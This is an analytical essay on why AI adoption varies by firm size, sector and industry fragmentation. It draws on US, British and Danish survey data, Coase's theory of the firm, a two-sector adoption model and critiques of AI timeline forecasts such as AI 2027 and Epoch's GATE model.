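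Benaich and Mrkšić (2025), in *‘AI roll-up’ investors think services firms can trade more like software companies*, argue against buying call centres. A call centre's owner does not control the work, because its clients choose the software and must approve any AI. Contracts now often last three years or less, which leaves little time to recover the cost of installing AI. Concentrix, a large call-centre company, had generative AI at over 1,000 customers, but its margin was still around 10%. Mrkšić runs PolyAI, which sells software to call centres and decided in 2019 not to buy call centres, so he is defending his own company's choice. The point about control is still convincing, because a roll-up removes the need to get many owners to agree but not the need to get clients to agree.

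Much of the argument against roll-ups concerns the price at which investors hope to sell. Suppose a buyer pays $10 million for an accounting firm with $10 million of revenue and raises its margin from 15% to 40%, bringing yearly profit to $4 million. Benaich and Mrkšić put the going price at about 6 times profit for a service company and 20 times or more for a software company. At 6 and 20 times profit, the firm would be worth $24 million as a service company and $80 million as a software company. Four fifths of the hoped-for $70 million gain depends on buyers valuing the firm as a software company. If they value it as a service company, the investors will gain less than they hoped, but the firm will still be using AI.

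Benaich and Mrkšić accept that private equity owners have pushed AI tools into health care and financial firms. Roll-ups should therefore speed up AI's spread where the owner controls both the work and the price, as in bookkeeping or managing rented homes. But they reach only the firms that investors buy, and each buyer has still bought only dozens of firms in trades that have many thousands.

### New firms that take the customers

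An industry can also change without its existing firms adopting anything. In February 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that AI will spread slowly even if it improves itself ever faster. It said that adoption follows an S-curve because integration is costly for companies, regulation appears along the way and the last adopters gain the least. The firm concluded that slower adoption lowers the risk that AI will displace workers suddenly.

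*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, quotes this argument and accepts it for existing firms, but asks what happens to the slow ones. If firms that use AI well become far more productive than the rest, customers should switch to them. Surveys could then find that few workers rely on AI even as the firms employing them gain a much larger share of sales. The blogger offers this tentatively and gives the example of a researcher who used Claude to make better charts than New Zealand's official statistics agency.

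A small shift of customers to new firms that use AI heavily can matter more than a lot of shallow adoption. Suppose the established firms in an industry use AI for 5% of their work and new firms use it for 60% of theirs. When the new firms have a tenth of the market, AI does 10.5% of the industry's work, more than twice as much as before, even though the established firms use it no more than they did.

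Displacement also follows an S-curve, however. If the new firms start with 1% of sales and double each year relative to the old firms, they reach half the market in between six and seven years. If they grow 25% a year relative to the old firms, they take more than 20 years. Whether displacement is faster than adoption by the old firms depends on that growth rate, which in turn depends on how readily customers switch and how fast a new firm can expand.

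In some trades customers switch very slowly. Small American homebuilders, for example, have survived for decades alongside much more productive large ones. The blogger cites the wide productivity gaps between firms in the same industry as a sign of how much room there is to displace the laggards, but the gaps are also evidence that laggards can survive. Benaich and Mrkšić point to Amazon, which beat the old retailers by starting afresh, but Sears did not go bankrupt until 2018, 23 years after Amazon sold its first book.

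Several buyers of accounting firms and rental agencies began as technology companies that could have competed for customers directly. According to PYMNTS, they buy these firms to keep the customer relationships, which suggests that they expect winning those customers one by one to take longer or cost more. Even in software, where anyone can enter, the recent surge of new apps has not led to more use.

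Licences slow entry further in professional services. Only a licensed accountant can sign an audit, and most American states do not allow people who aren't lawyers to own part of a law firm. An entrant can hire licence holders, but they still have to read what they sign, so its output can grow only as fast as their checking does. Entrants are therefore most likely to displace incumbents quickly in work that needs no licence and that customers can buy from anywhere, such as translation, illustration or routine software. Nobody has yet measured the market share of AI-based entrants well enough to settle the disagreement.

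### Coase and the size of firms

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist, even though markets can organize production, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check the work, whereas a manager can tell an employee what to do. But managing gets harder as a firm grows, so a firm takes on tasks until organizing one more inside would cost as much as buying it outside.

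Suppose a firm spends $1 organizing its first in-house task, $2 organizing its second and so on, while buying any task from outside costs $40 in searching, negotiating and checking. The firm does 40 tasks itself and buys the rest. AI agents could lower both costs.

| What agents do | Cost of organizing the nth task inside | Cost of buying it outside | Tasks done inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n dollars | $40 | 40 |
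| Halve the outside cost | n dollars | $20 | 20 |
| Halve both costs | n/2 dollars | $20 | 40 |
| Halve the outside cost and cut the inside cost by three quarters | n/4 dollars | $20 | 80 |

Firms grow if agents cut the cost of managing by a larger proportion than the cost of contracting, and shrink if the reverse is true.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give reasons to expect firms to grow. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and most would rather not work, so large companies need layers of managers to inform and supervise them. Agents can share information almost instantly, and their designers can try to remove the motive to shirk. The more work a firm's agents do, the more data it has to improve them, and it can copy each improvement to every agent it runs. Agents that carry skills from one field to another could also let a firm enter new industries.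 In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, the cost of combining different skills in one firm falls gradually until the economy suddenly shifts from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

Hadfield and Koh qualify this argument. Developers cannot be sure what goals their agents have learned, so a firm may still need to monitor the agents it uses. If copies of one agent work throughout a company, they may all make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh also note that a large firm need not have market power.

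The same technology could also help small firms compete with large ones. A small firm is at a disadvantage partly because it cannot employ a lawyer, a purchasing manager and an accountant. According to General Catalyst, small businesses in America spend an average of $13,300 a year on legal services, while companies with revenue of $5 billion to $10 billion spend $30 million to $80 million. If an agent can find a specialist, agree on terms and check the work at almost no cost, a dental practice can buy services as needed and have much of the same support as a chain. Hadfield and Koh themselves expect agents to reduce the cost of searching and transacting in markets. On a building site, a contractor's agent could tell the electrician within seconds that the plasterer is running late.

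AI agents search best when the buyer's needs are simple. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which people send AI copies of themselves to look for a partner among an unlimited number of other copies. When a good match depends on many qualities, small errors in the copies add up, and people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by sending a copy. An agent can find the cheapest bearing of a given size, but it may judge poorly which builder a client will get on with for a year.

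Contracts between firms also raise unsettled questions about who authorized an agent and who pays for its mistakes. Hadfield and Koh note that agents lack the registered identities that let others hold people and companies to a contract in court. One remedy would make a registered person or company responsible for everything an agent does, but courts seldom hold anyone liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. Governments would probably have to write new rules. In the meantime, agents can already do a good deal of work inside companies.

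For the next few years, then, agents will probably reduce the cost of managing faster than the cost of contracting, which favours large firms. Companies that reorganize gain most from this, but many large companies are slow to do so. If identity and liability rules are introduced later, the advantage could shift back towards small firms.

### How soon, and for which kind of fragmentation

Packaged agents for standardized tasks can reach small firms within a year or two, because a firm can use one without asking anyone else. The firm also doesn't have to change much of its work, so the gain is modest. Installers and roll-ups could change thousands of mid-sized companies by about 2030, but each company still has to reorganize as other firms do. An experienced team makes the reorganization cheaper and an owner can insist on it, but neither can make a client or an insurer move faster. In Anthropic's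 example, the physicians' agent can write a request for approval in seconds, but the patient still has to wait for the insurer.

All of this helps mainly with horizontal fragmentation. An investor who buys 20 electrical contractors gets a bigger electrical contractor whose schedule on each site still depends on the plasterer's. To remove that dependence, the investor would also have to buy the plasterer and the other trades on the same site and keep them all busy, which is a much harder business to run. Otherwise the trades have to let their agents agree on dates and on who pays for a delay, which requires the same shared rules as between any other pair of firms.

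## What surveys of AI use show by firm size and sector

If fragmentation slows adoption, AI use should be lower in small firms than in large ones, and lower in industries made up mostly of small firms. Surveys can test both predictions, but their estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a fifth to nearly nine in ten, so the results depend heavily on what each survey counts.

### The Census survey

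The main official source on business AI use in the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and contacts a sixth of them every two weeks, so it reaches each business once every 12 weeks. The sample includes employers of every size but leaves out farms, railroads and government, so the survey cannot show whether the major railroads are as slow to adopt AI as their weak competition would suggest.

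*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers to extra questions on AI that the bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Answering was voluntary, and about 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%. The bureau groups businesses by state, sector and three size classes, and gives extra weight to answers from the groups that reply least. It cannot correct in the same way if firms interested in AI are more likely to reply. For example, if 18% of firms used AI, and 12% of the users replied but only 10% of the others, the survey would report 21%.

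The wording of the question has made a larger difference. Until autumn 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). In November 2025, the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Manufacturing's figure rose by 159%, compared with 47% in professional services, so a chart that joins the two series would show a surge in factories' AI use that did not happen.

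The bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence", and explains that this was formerly called AI. Kent Applied tracks the results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the last survey with the old term, 24.6% of firms used AI. In the next two, the figures were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference nationally. The latest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, compares with 17.3% a year earlier.

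### Firm size

The figures that Willison compiled for seven sizes of firm are averages of six surveys up to October 4, 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The largest firms use AI almost twice as often as small ones, as the fixed-cost rule predicts. The rule also predicts that use rises with each step in size, but use hardly changes among firms with fewer than 50 employees. The very smallest firms use AI slightly more often than the next two size groups.

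One likely reason is that many tiny firms consist of consultants, designers or other professionals whose work chatbots can help with. New firms are also active users of AI, and most new firms are small. In a two-person firm, the owner who answers the survey knows who uses which tools.

Timing may also have been a factor. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In May, fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees used AI. Between May and October, that share rose by at least three percentage points, about as much as the share among the largest firms.

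A large firm is more likely to answer yes to a yes-or-no question about AI use even if its workers use AI no more than anyone else, because one user among 300 employees is enough. But if firms answered on that basis, the gap between small and large firms would be much wider. Suppose the average firm in the smallest group has two workers. For 23% of these firms to say yes, each worker would need about a 12% chance of being a user. At that rate, if workers chose independently, 98% of firms with 30 workers would have at least one user, yet only 24% of firms with 20 to 49 employees said yes. Colleagues tend to make similar choices, which explains some of the difference. But managers of larger firms probably also expect more than one employee using a chatbot before they answer yes. The survey may therefore understate how much more access to AI people in large firms have.

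Large firms' lead in AI use is greatest in sectors whose work suits AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use it. Across the economy, 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and those firms employed 32% of workers.

### Why other surveys report far more

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, compares the Census survey with two others from late 2025. One covered 1,032 American executives and was run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which also supplied the US data for Yotzov and colleagues. The other surveyed individual workers about generative AI.

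| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Someone at a business | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms, with 32% of workers |
| Atlanta Fed | Senior executives | Any of seven AI technologies on a list | 69% of the firms sampled; 78% when weighted by employment |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Generative AI used for one's job | 41% of workers |

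Part of the gap comes from which firms each survey covered. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. These firms made up 90% of the businesses that answered the Census survey but 38% of those in the Atlanta Fed's. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but were 27% of the Atlanta Fed's sample. This large share suits the survey's purpose, since these firms employ 56% of workers, but it raises any unweighted average of AI use.

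Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between it and the Atlanta Fed's 78%. The other 46 points must come from something else, most likely differences in the question asked and who answered it. This casts doubt on Allen's view that the gap is probably due mainly to whom the surveys sample and whether they count firms or workers.

The Atlanta Fed asks executives to tick what their firm uses from a list that includes visual content creation, robotics and text generation. A list reminds people of uses they would not otherwise think of as AI. Census respondents must decide for themselves what counts, and about a tenth say they don't know. Executives may know more about their firms, but they may also feel pressure to report that they use AI.

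Workers' answers suggest that the Census figure is too low as a measure of any AI use. If 41% of workers use generative AI in their jobs, firms with at least one user must employ well over 41% of workers, because few firms consist entirely of users. Yet the Census Bureau's broadest measure, which covers firms whose workers use AI for any task, is only 41% when weighted by employment. Some employees probably use AI without their managers' knowledge. The Census figure is therefore better read as the share of firms that regard AI as part of how they do business, and the executives' figure as a ceiling on how many workers have access to it.

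Two higher figures need more caution. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, a business payment card company that sees only its own customers' spending. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that nearly nine in ten respondents' organizations regularly used AI in at least one function. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of those respondents worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

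### Britain

Estimates for Britain vary just as widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite an official survey in which 9% of firms used AI in 2023 and a business group's survey in which 49% did in 2025. For their own panel, the Bank of England asks executives the same kind of checklist question as the Atlanta Fed. In that panel, use rose from 61% of firms in early 2025 to 71% around the end of that year.

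Yotzov and colleagues matched the panel with company accounts and found that larger British firms were more likely to use AI, even among firms in the same industry and after allowing for productivity, pay and the age of the directors. The concentration of big companies in finance and similar fields therefore does not fully explain the difference. The fixed cost of adoption could also contribute, as could better management, which the panel does not measure.

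Firms with younger directors were also more likely to use AI, and their executives used it for more hours a week. These firms, like the tiny American ones, show that the people running a firm can matter as much as its size.

### Sectors

AI use varies more by sector than by firm size. The first column of figures in the table shows the share of firms using AI in the Census surveys at the end of 2025, and the second shows the share of workers using generative AI in November 2025. Both come from Allen, but the manufacturing figures are calculated from the growth rates he reports. The descriptions of the firms are rough.

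| Sector | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI | Typical firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% | Software and telecoms giants, many small publishers |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% | Mostly small practices, a few very large firms |
| Finance | 30% | 63% | Large banks and insurers, many small agencies |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% | Mostly small agencies and landlords |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% | National and regional distributors |
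| Manufacturing | about 12% | about 40% | Large plants and many small suppliers |
| Hotels and restaurants | 8% | 21% | Mostly small, with some large chains |

The ranking of sectors by AI use follows the kind of work much more closely than the size of the firms. Lawyers, accountants and estate agents often work in small offices, but their sectors are well ahead of manufacturing. Restaurants are also small, but they come last, and unlike accountants' work, most of theirs is physical. Surveys of workers give nearly the same ranking, although their results do not depend on how an industry's workers are divided among firms.

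Among health care businesses, 27.6% used AI in the survey ending October 4, 2026, which is above the national rate. Outpatient providers, such as doctors' offices, used AI about twice as often as nursing homes and other residential care, according to Kent Applied. Outpatient providers are mostly small practices, while nursing homes need large staffs, so size does not appear to be the main influence on AI use within the sector.

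Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that scores of how well AI suits a job explain some, but far from all, of the variation in AI use between occupations. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used generative AI. People who do very similar work therefore often differ in whether they use AI, and their employers may account for some of that difference.

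The sector figures have two weaknesses. Professional services include computer consultancies as well as law firms, so programmers may account for much of the sector's lead. The Census Bureau also excludes businesses that operate in more than one sector from its sector figures, though it counts them in the national total. A retail chain that runs a separate warehousing business, for example, might not count towards the 14% of retailers that used AI in May 2026. These excluded businesses are probably larger than average, so the figures may understate AI use in sectors with many diversified companies.

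### Does industry structure predict AI use?

A direct test would compare each industry's concentration with its use of AI. Economists, including Firooz and colleagues, have mostly studied the reverse effect, whether AI makes industries more concentrated. *Competition in the age of AI* reports a link between concentration in AI innovation and concentration in sales, but this offers little evidence about ordinary users of AI.

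Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined more directly how firms depend on one another. They used a European survey of firms with at least ten employees, covering 24 industries in 15 countries between 2021 and 2025. For each industry, they estimated how much it buys from suppliers such as energy, transport, telecoms and legal firms, and how much regulation protects those suppliers from competition.

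Industries that relied more on protected suppliers used AI somewhat less. An increase of one standard deviation in this reliance was associated with a decrease of about a tenth of a standard deviation in AI use, measured by an index of seven technologies. Reliance had almost no association with the share of firms that used no AI, so it seems to affect how much firms do with AI rather than whether they start. The estimated effect for 2025 alone was similar in size, but with a quarter as many observations it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

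This only weakly supports the claim that dependence on other firms slows adoption. Expensive electricity or telecoms could produce the same pattern even if firms had no difficulty coordinating. The measure also covers only a few supplying industries, so it misses relationships such as a building contractor's dependence on a plasterer.

Cette and colleagues found that average firm size had no detectable effect on AI use when they controlled for both country and industry. It was significant only when they dropped one of those controls. Industries or countries with larger firms may use AI more, but possibly because of some other feature they share. This doesn't contradict the British finding, which comes from comparing large and small firms within an industry. An industry's average firm size also doesn't show how its work is divided, since ten giants and a thousand tiny firms can have the same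 average size as a thousand medium-sized ones.

The method cannot test the effect of market concentration, because controlling for industry removes whatever an industry has in common across Europe, including its usual market structure. If steelmaking is concentrated everywhere and restaurants nowhere, for example, the comparison leaves out that difference.

The obstacles that European firms reported are more informative about fixed costs. Only about 4% of firms said AI was too expensive, while close to a fifth named a lack of expertise or suitable data, incompatible equipment, or no use for it. In 2025, these practical obstacles were the only ones clearly linked to whether firms used three or more AI technologies. Between 2021 and 2024, cost and worries about law, ethics and privacy had mattered more. Cette and colleagues suggest that AI providers' low prices may have hidden the cost, or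 that firms count the expense of training and adapting their systems under other headings.

### Chatbots and agents

Under both the Census Bureau's main question and the executives' checklist, a firm with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a firm whose agents process all its invoices. The claim about fragmentation applies mostly to agents, and evidence about agents has to come from what firms do with AI.

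Firm size matters less for simple tools. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, use of large language models was similar across all firm sizes except the largest. The adoption rule predicts this pattern when the fixed cost is almost zero, which may also explain why small firms of different sizes have similar adoption rates in the Census data.

AI use within firms is still narrow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%), and information technology (41%). Sourcing, production and distribution were among the least common. A firm can write an advertisement or a business plan on its own, but buying supplies and delivering goods involve other firms' systems. Vertical and technical fragmentation would therefore produce this pattern.

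Low use of AI in production and delivery also has a simpler explanation. Most firms that use AI sell services, and a service business such as an accounting firm manufactures and ships little. A fairer comparison would include only manufacturers and distributors, and test whether those that share data with their suppliers use AI more in purchasing than those that do not.

Workers mostly use generative AI to help with their own tasks. Writing or editing was the most common use (85%), followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two thirds of the firms used AI only to assist with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a few.

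Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested in changing their operations, were more likely to report that AI had reduced their workforce. After Bonney and colleagues controlled for those two factors, workers' use of AI for tasks had no significant link with job cuts. Tabarrok reports that only 2.0% of businesses said AI had lowered their employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% said it had raised it. Answers were similar across firm sizes.

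Executives report similarly small effects on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues converted the answers into a rough average and found that AI had raised sales per employee by about 0.3% over three years. Executives expected a further 1.4% over the next three, and those at larger firms expected more. In a separate survey, American employees reported using AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, or about 4.5% of a 40-hour week.

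Payroll records from Denmark suggest that AI may be changing small firms more than large ones. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind its earlier trend than employment at firms without AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which had hired fewer people rather than dismissing any.

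The Danish adopters were larger on average than non-adopters, so size did help firms adopt AI. After adoption, the smaller ones changed more, which fits the idea that they have less to reorganize. But firms that adopted AI so early are unusual, and some small ones may have turned to it because they already expected to grow more slowly. The records also cover only how many people the firms employed, not whether an agent had taken over the work of those they did not hire.

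## What adoption lags do to AI timelines

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes forecasts of when AI will transform the economy as unavoidably joint, because they combine a view of what AI will be able to do with a view of how far it will spread. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore still disagree by decades about when that transformation will happen.

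### Three dates

Forecasters would talk past each other less if they gave three dates instead of one:

- The capability date is when an AI system can do a given kind of work.
- The research date is when AI makes AI research itself much faster.
- The wide-use date is when AI does a given share of the work across most of the economy.

The deployment lag runs from the first of these dates to the last. The research date can fall almost anywhere. For example, AI could greatly speed up the design of new AI models before it can install a boiler, so the research date may come before the capability date for much of the economy.

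The date when AI is widely used also depends on how we measure use. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues suggests that this date has already passed if we count the firms that use AI, but it is still far off if we measure the share of work that AI does.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) between October 2025 and February 2026. All three expert groups expected AI in 2030 to be far more capable than it was at the time, yet the economists expected US output, productivity and labour-force participation to stay close to their historical trends. They may expect a long deployment lag, or they may think that even widely used AI will add little. These two beliefs have different consequences after 2030.

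### Why fragmentation matters less inside AI companies

A handful of companies do most of the research at the frontier of AI. Each controls its own models, code and research tools, so it can let an agent run experiments without asking a supplier or customer. Each also spends so much on research that the fixed cost of connecting an agent hardly matters, and competition from close rivals gives it a reason to adopt agents quickly. The research date therefore depends much less on industry structure than the wide-use date does.

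As in other work, though, the steps that agents don't speed up limit the pace. If researchers spend half of a ten-week project waiting for experiments to run, agents that did everything else instantly would only double its speed. Agents might also shorten the wait. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how superhuman AI researchers do this in *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. They watch every experiment and stop the unpromising ones early, which frees computers for better ones. If that saved two of the five weeks of waiting, the project would go more than three times as fast as it would without agents.

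Research also takes judgment about which questions are worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

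AI companies depend on other firms for chips and data centres. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, assumes that the cost of adding computing capacity rises faster than the amount added, because of bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. This dependence is a kind of vertical fragmentation, but it involves few firms and very large orders, so the parties have good reason to solve their problems quickly.

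Some skills may also be impossible to learn in a lab. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about 20 years to develop and still depended on field trials. Writing software is closer to chess, since a computer can check much of the result, while running an insurer's claims department is closer to driving. If AI has to learn such work on the job, slow deployment also delays the capability date, because agents can't learn from workplaces that don't use them.

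### An example with two sectors

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI becomes able to do the work of two sectors in the same year. Sector A has 40% of all jobs, and its firms can mostly adopt AI on their own. Sector B has the other 60% and is fragmented. In each, AI's share of the work follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Sector A reaches its midpoint after 3 years with a growth rate of r = 1, and sector B after 12 years with r = 0.4. These rates are close to those for the adoption of hybrid corn in Iowa and Tennessee.

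If work is proportional to jobs, AI's share of all work after t years is

U(t) = 0.4 / (1 + exp(−(t − 3))) + 0.6 / (1 + exp(−0.4(t − 12)))

AI's share of all work passes 50% after about 8 years, when AI does 99% of the work in sector A but only 17% in sector B. Its share passes 90% after about 16 years. The table shows the effect of speeding up sector B, such as through a shared standard or a cheap packaged product.

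| Sector B | Years to 50% of all work | Years to 90% of all work |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint 12, r = 0.4 | 8 | 16 |
| Midpoint 6, r = 0.4 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Midpoint 12, r = 0.8 | 10 | 14 |
| Midpoint 6, r = 0.8 | 4.7 | 8 |

Halving sector B's midpoint and doubling its speed halves the time to 90%, although the AI is the same in every row. In the third row, a faster climb delays the 50% point by two years, because a steeper curve with the same midpoint starts later and sector B contributes less in the early years. The midpoint is the more important number for a forecaster to get right.

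Fitting a single curve to early data from the whole economy can badly underestimate how long adoption will take. In the first row, AI does about 5% of all work after one year and 22% after three. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% after 4.7 years and 90% after 7.5. AI actually reaches those levels after 8 and 16 years, because nearly all the adoption in the first three years was in sector A.

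The example leaves out several things that could matter a great deal. Sector B's ceiling might be lower than 100%, since some of its work may need records that agents can't reach. With a ceiling of 70%, AI would pass half of all work only about a year later than in the example, but it would never get past 82%. New firms built around AI could also take sector B's customers before its existing firms adopt anything, which would make the midpoint earlier. Finally, the two sectors would rarely share one capability date, because AI becomes able to do different jobs at different times.

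### From revenue back to research

AI companies fund research partly from what customers pay them, so slow deployment could delay the research date by reducing their revenue. In the example, if revenue is proportional to the work AI does, sector A supplies 93% of it after three years and 80% after eight. If sector B never adopted AI, the companies would lose only 7% of their revenue in year three. Fragmentation in most of the economy would therefore do little to slow research early on, when a few sectors supply most of the revenue.

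That changes if investors are paying in advance for sales they expect in sector B. An AI company that spends several times its revenue on data centres is relying on customers it does not yet have. If construction and health care adopted AI more slowly than expected, investors might cut funding years before those sectors mattered to revenue. GATE can optionally model uncertainty about how much work AI will be able to do. Erdil and colleagues expect this uncertainty to reduce or delay investment in AI. Uncertainty about how fast customers will adopt AI should have a similar effect.

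### How long earlier technologies took

Forecasters often take their historical baseline from the economist Diego Comin and his co-authors. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the work to 31 technologies, including newer information and green energy technologies. It found an average lag of 41 years, and also that lags had declined.

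These figures are easy to misuse because they measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long it takes to become widely used there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (2013), Comin and Mestieri found that the arrival lags of rich and poor countries had converged, while their long-run levels of use had diverged. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. It treats each country's history as roughly the same curve, moved sideways by the date of arrival and up or down by how intensively the country uses the technology. Griliches had described the spread of hybrid corn in a similar way.

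Adoption lags for past technologies are useful for forecasting AI deployment because they include the effects of every obstacle people met, such as reorganization, coordination and law. A forecaster therefore doesn't have to list the obstacles in advance. The figures also come from outside the AI industry, so the industry's hopes for AI don't bias them.

But AI has hardly any arrival lag. Anyone with an internet connection can use a new model within hours of its release, unless its developer or their government blocks it, whereas a country that wanted railways had to build them. The date implied by a 45-year lag also depends on when one starts counting. It is 2067 if the count starts with ChatGPT's release in 2022, but around 2000 if it starts with the first neural networks in the 1950s. AI can also do part of the work of installing itself, which no earlier technology could.

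The findings on intensity apply better to AI, because most of the lag is now in depth of use. In the WIPO study, developing countries used technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology closed by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. For technologies developed since 1925, gaps closed three times as fast as for earlier ones. Comin and colleagues also found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve when measured by intensity of use, so the curves in the two-sector example are a simplification.

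It isn't clear that technologies now spread faster by every measure. Second Thoughts recounts a comparison discussed in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay: about 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But computers were expensive, and their owners may have used them for many more hours, so generative AI may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

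### How forecasts treat deployment

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*. In Understanding AI's summary, it argues that AI systems will soon reach human-level intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves, greatly accelerating scientific discovery and economic growth. The decisive work happens in relative isolation inside a lab, and people then quickly give AI systems more and more autonomy. In this scenario, the timing of the research therefore largely determines when AI comes into wide use.

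For *AI 2027*'s timeline to hold, a far more capable AI would have to get past the obstacles between firms quickly. It might do so by running new companies that displace the old ones, or by handling contracts and integration so well that partners gladly accept it. Better models make both more likely, but they cannot by themselves make a supplier accept an agent or settle who pays for its mistakes. *AI 2027* is therefore most likely to be too early about sectors where deployment depends on other firms' permission.

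In GATE, a more formal model of deployment, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first significant automation, for example, each tenfold increase lets AI do roughly another quarter of tasks. A single planner decides how much to invest in chips, other equipment and research, and which tasks to give to AI, to make a representative household as well off as possible over time. Higher output pays for more AI, which raises output further.

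GATE does include some delays. Its formula for investment in ordinary equipment is

I = i + a·i² / (2K)

where K is the existing stock, i is the amount added, I is what it costs and a sets how costly it is to hurry. With a = 2 and a stock of 100, adding 10 costs 11, and adding 100 in a single year costs 200. The tasks that AI cannot yet do also hold back output, because GATE treats tasks as complements.

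These delays affect how fast the economy can build equipment, but they don't include the time a firm needs to find a vendor or persuade a partner. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that using a planner leaves out market structure and competition, and they hope to add them. But they mention only the markets for computing power and AI research, so that extension would still not describe a thousand small firms that each have to connect an agent. GATE's date for wide use should therefore be too early for fragmented industries. Its growth estimate could still be too low, because the model leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI.

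A forecaster could partly account for adoption lags without rebuilding the GATE model by treating its share of automated tasks as the share AI is able to do at each date, then applying a separate adoption curve to each sector. The result would still overstate the feedback from deployment to investment, since slower deployment would leave less money to invest.

Hodak, Lakhani and Cheng (2025), in *Decoding AI Diffusion*, go furthest in distinguishing between industries. Their framework, published by the research group Convergence Analysis, sorts 15 factors into five categories: technological readiness, workforce, investment, markets and competition, and regulation. Applying it to two kinds of finance, they expect AI to quickly take over most of the work at high-frequency trading firms, which have modern systems, fierce competition and plenty of AI specialists. They expect a longer and more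 uneven change at retail banks because these have old computer systems, heavier regulation and more cautious cultures.

The comparison is consistent with the evidence on rivalry and in-house software. However, the 15 factors include neither firm size nor whether firms' systems connect. A forecaster could therefore rate small building contractors as likely adopters because they are competitive and short of workers, and overlook that their size and unconnected systems might still slow them down. The framework also has no weights or dates, so forecasters can use it to rank industries but not to estimate how many years separate them.

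Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay in AI's impact to come after the necessary capabilities exist. They therefore argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that neither disappointing models nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They say the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. This makes their view hard to check against events, although they argue that detailed scenarios only make sense to people who expect superintelligence.

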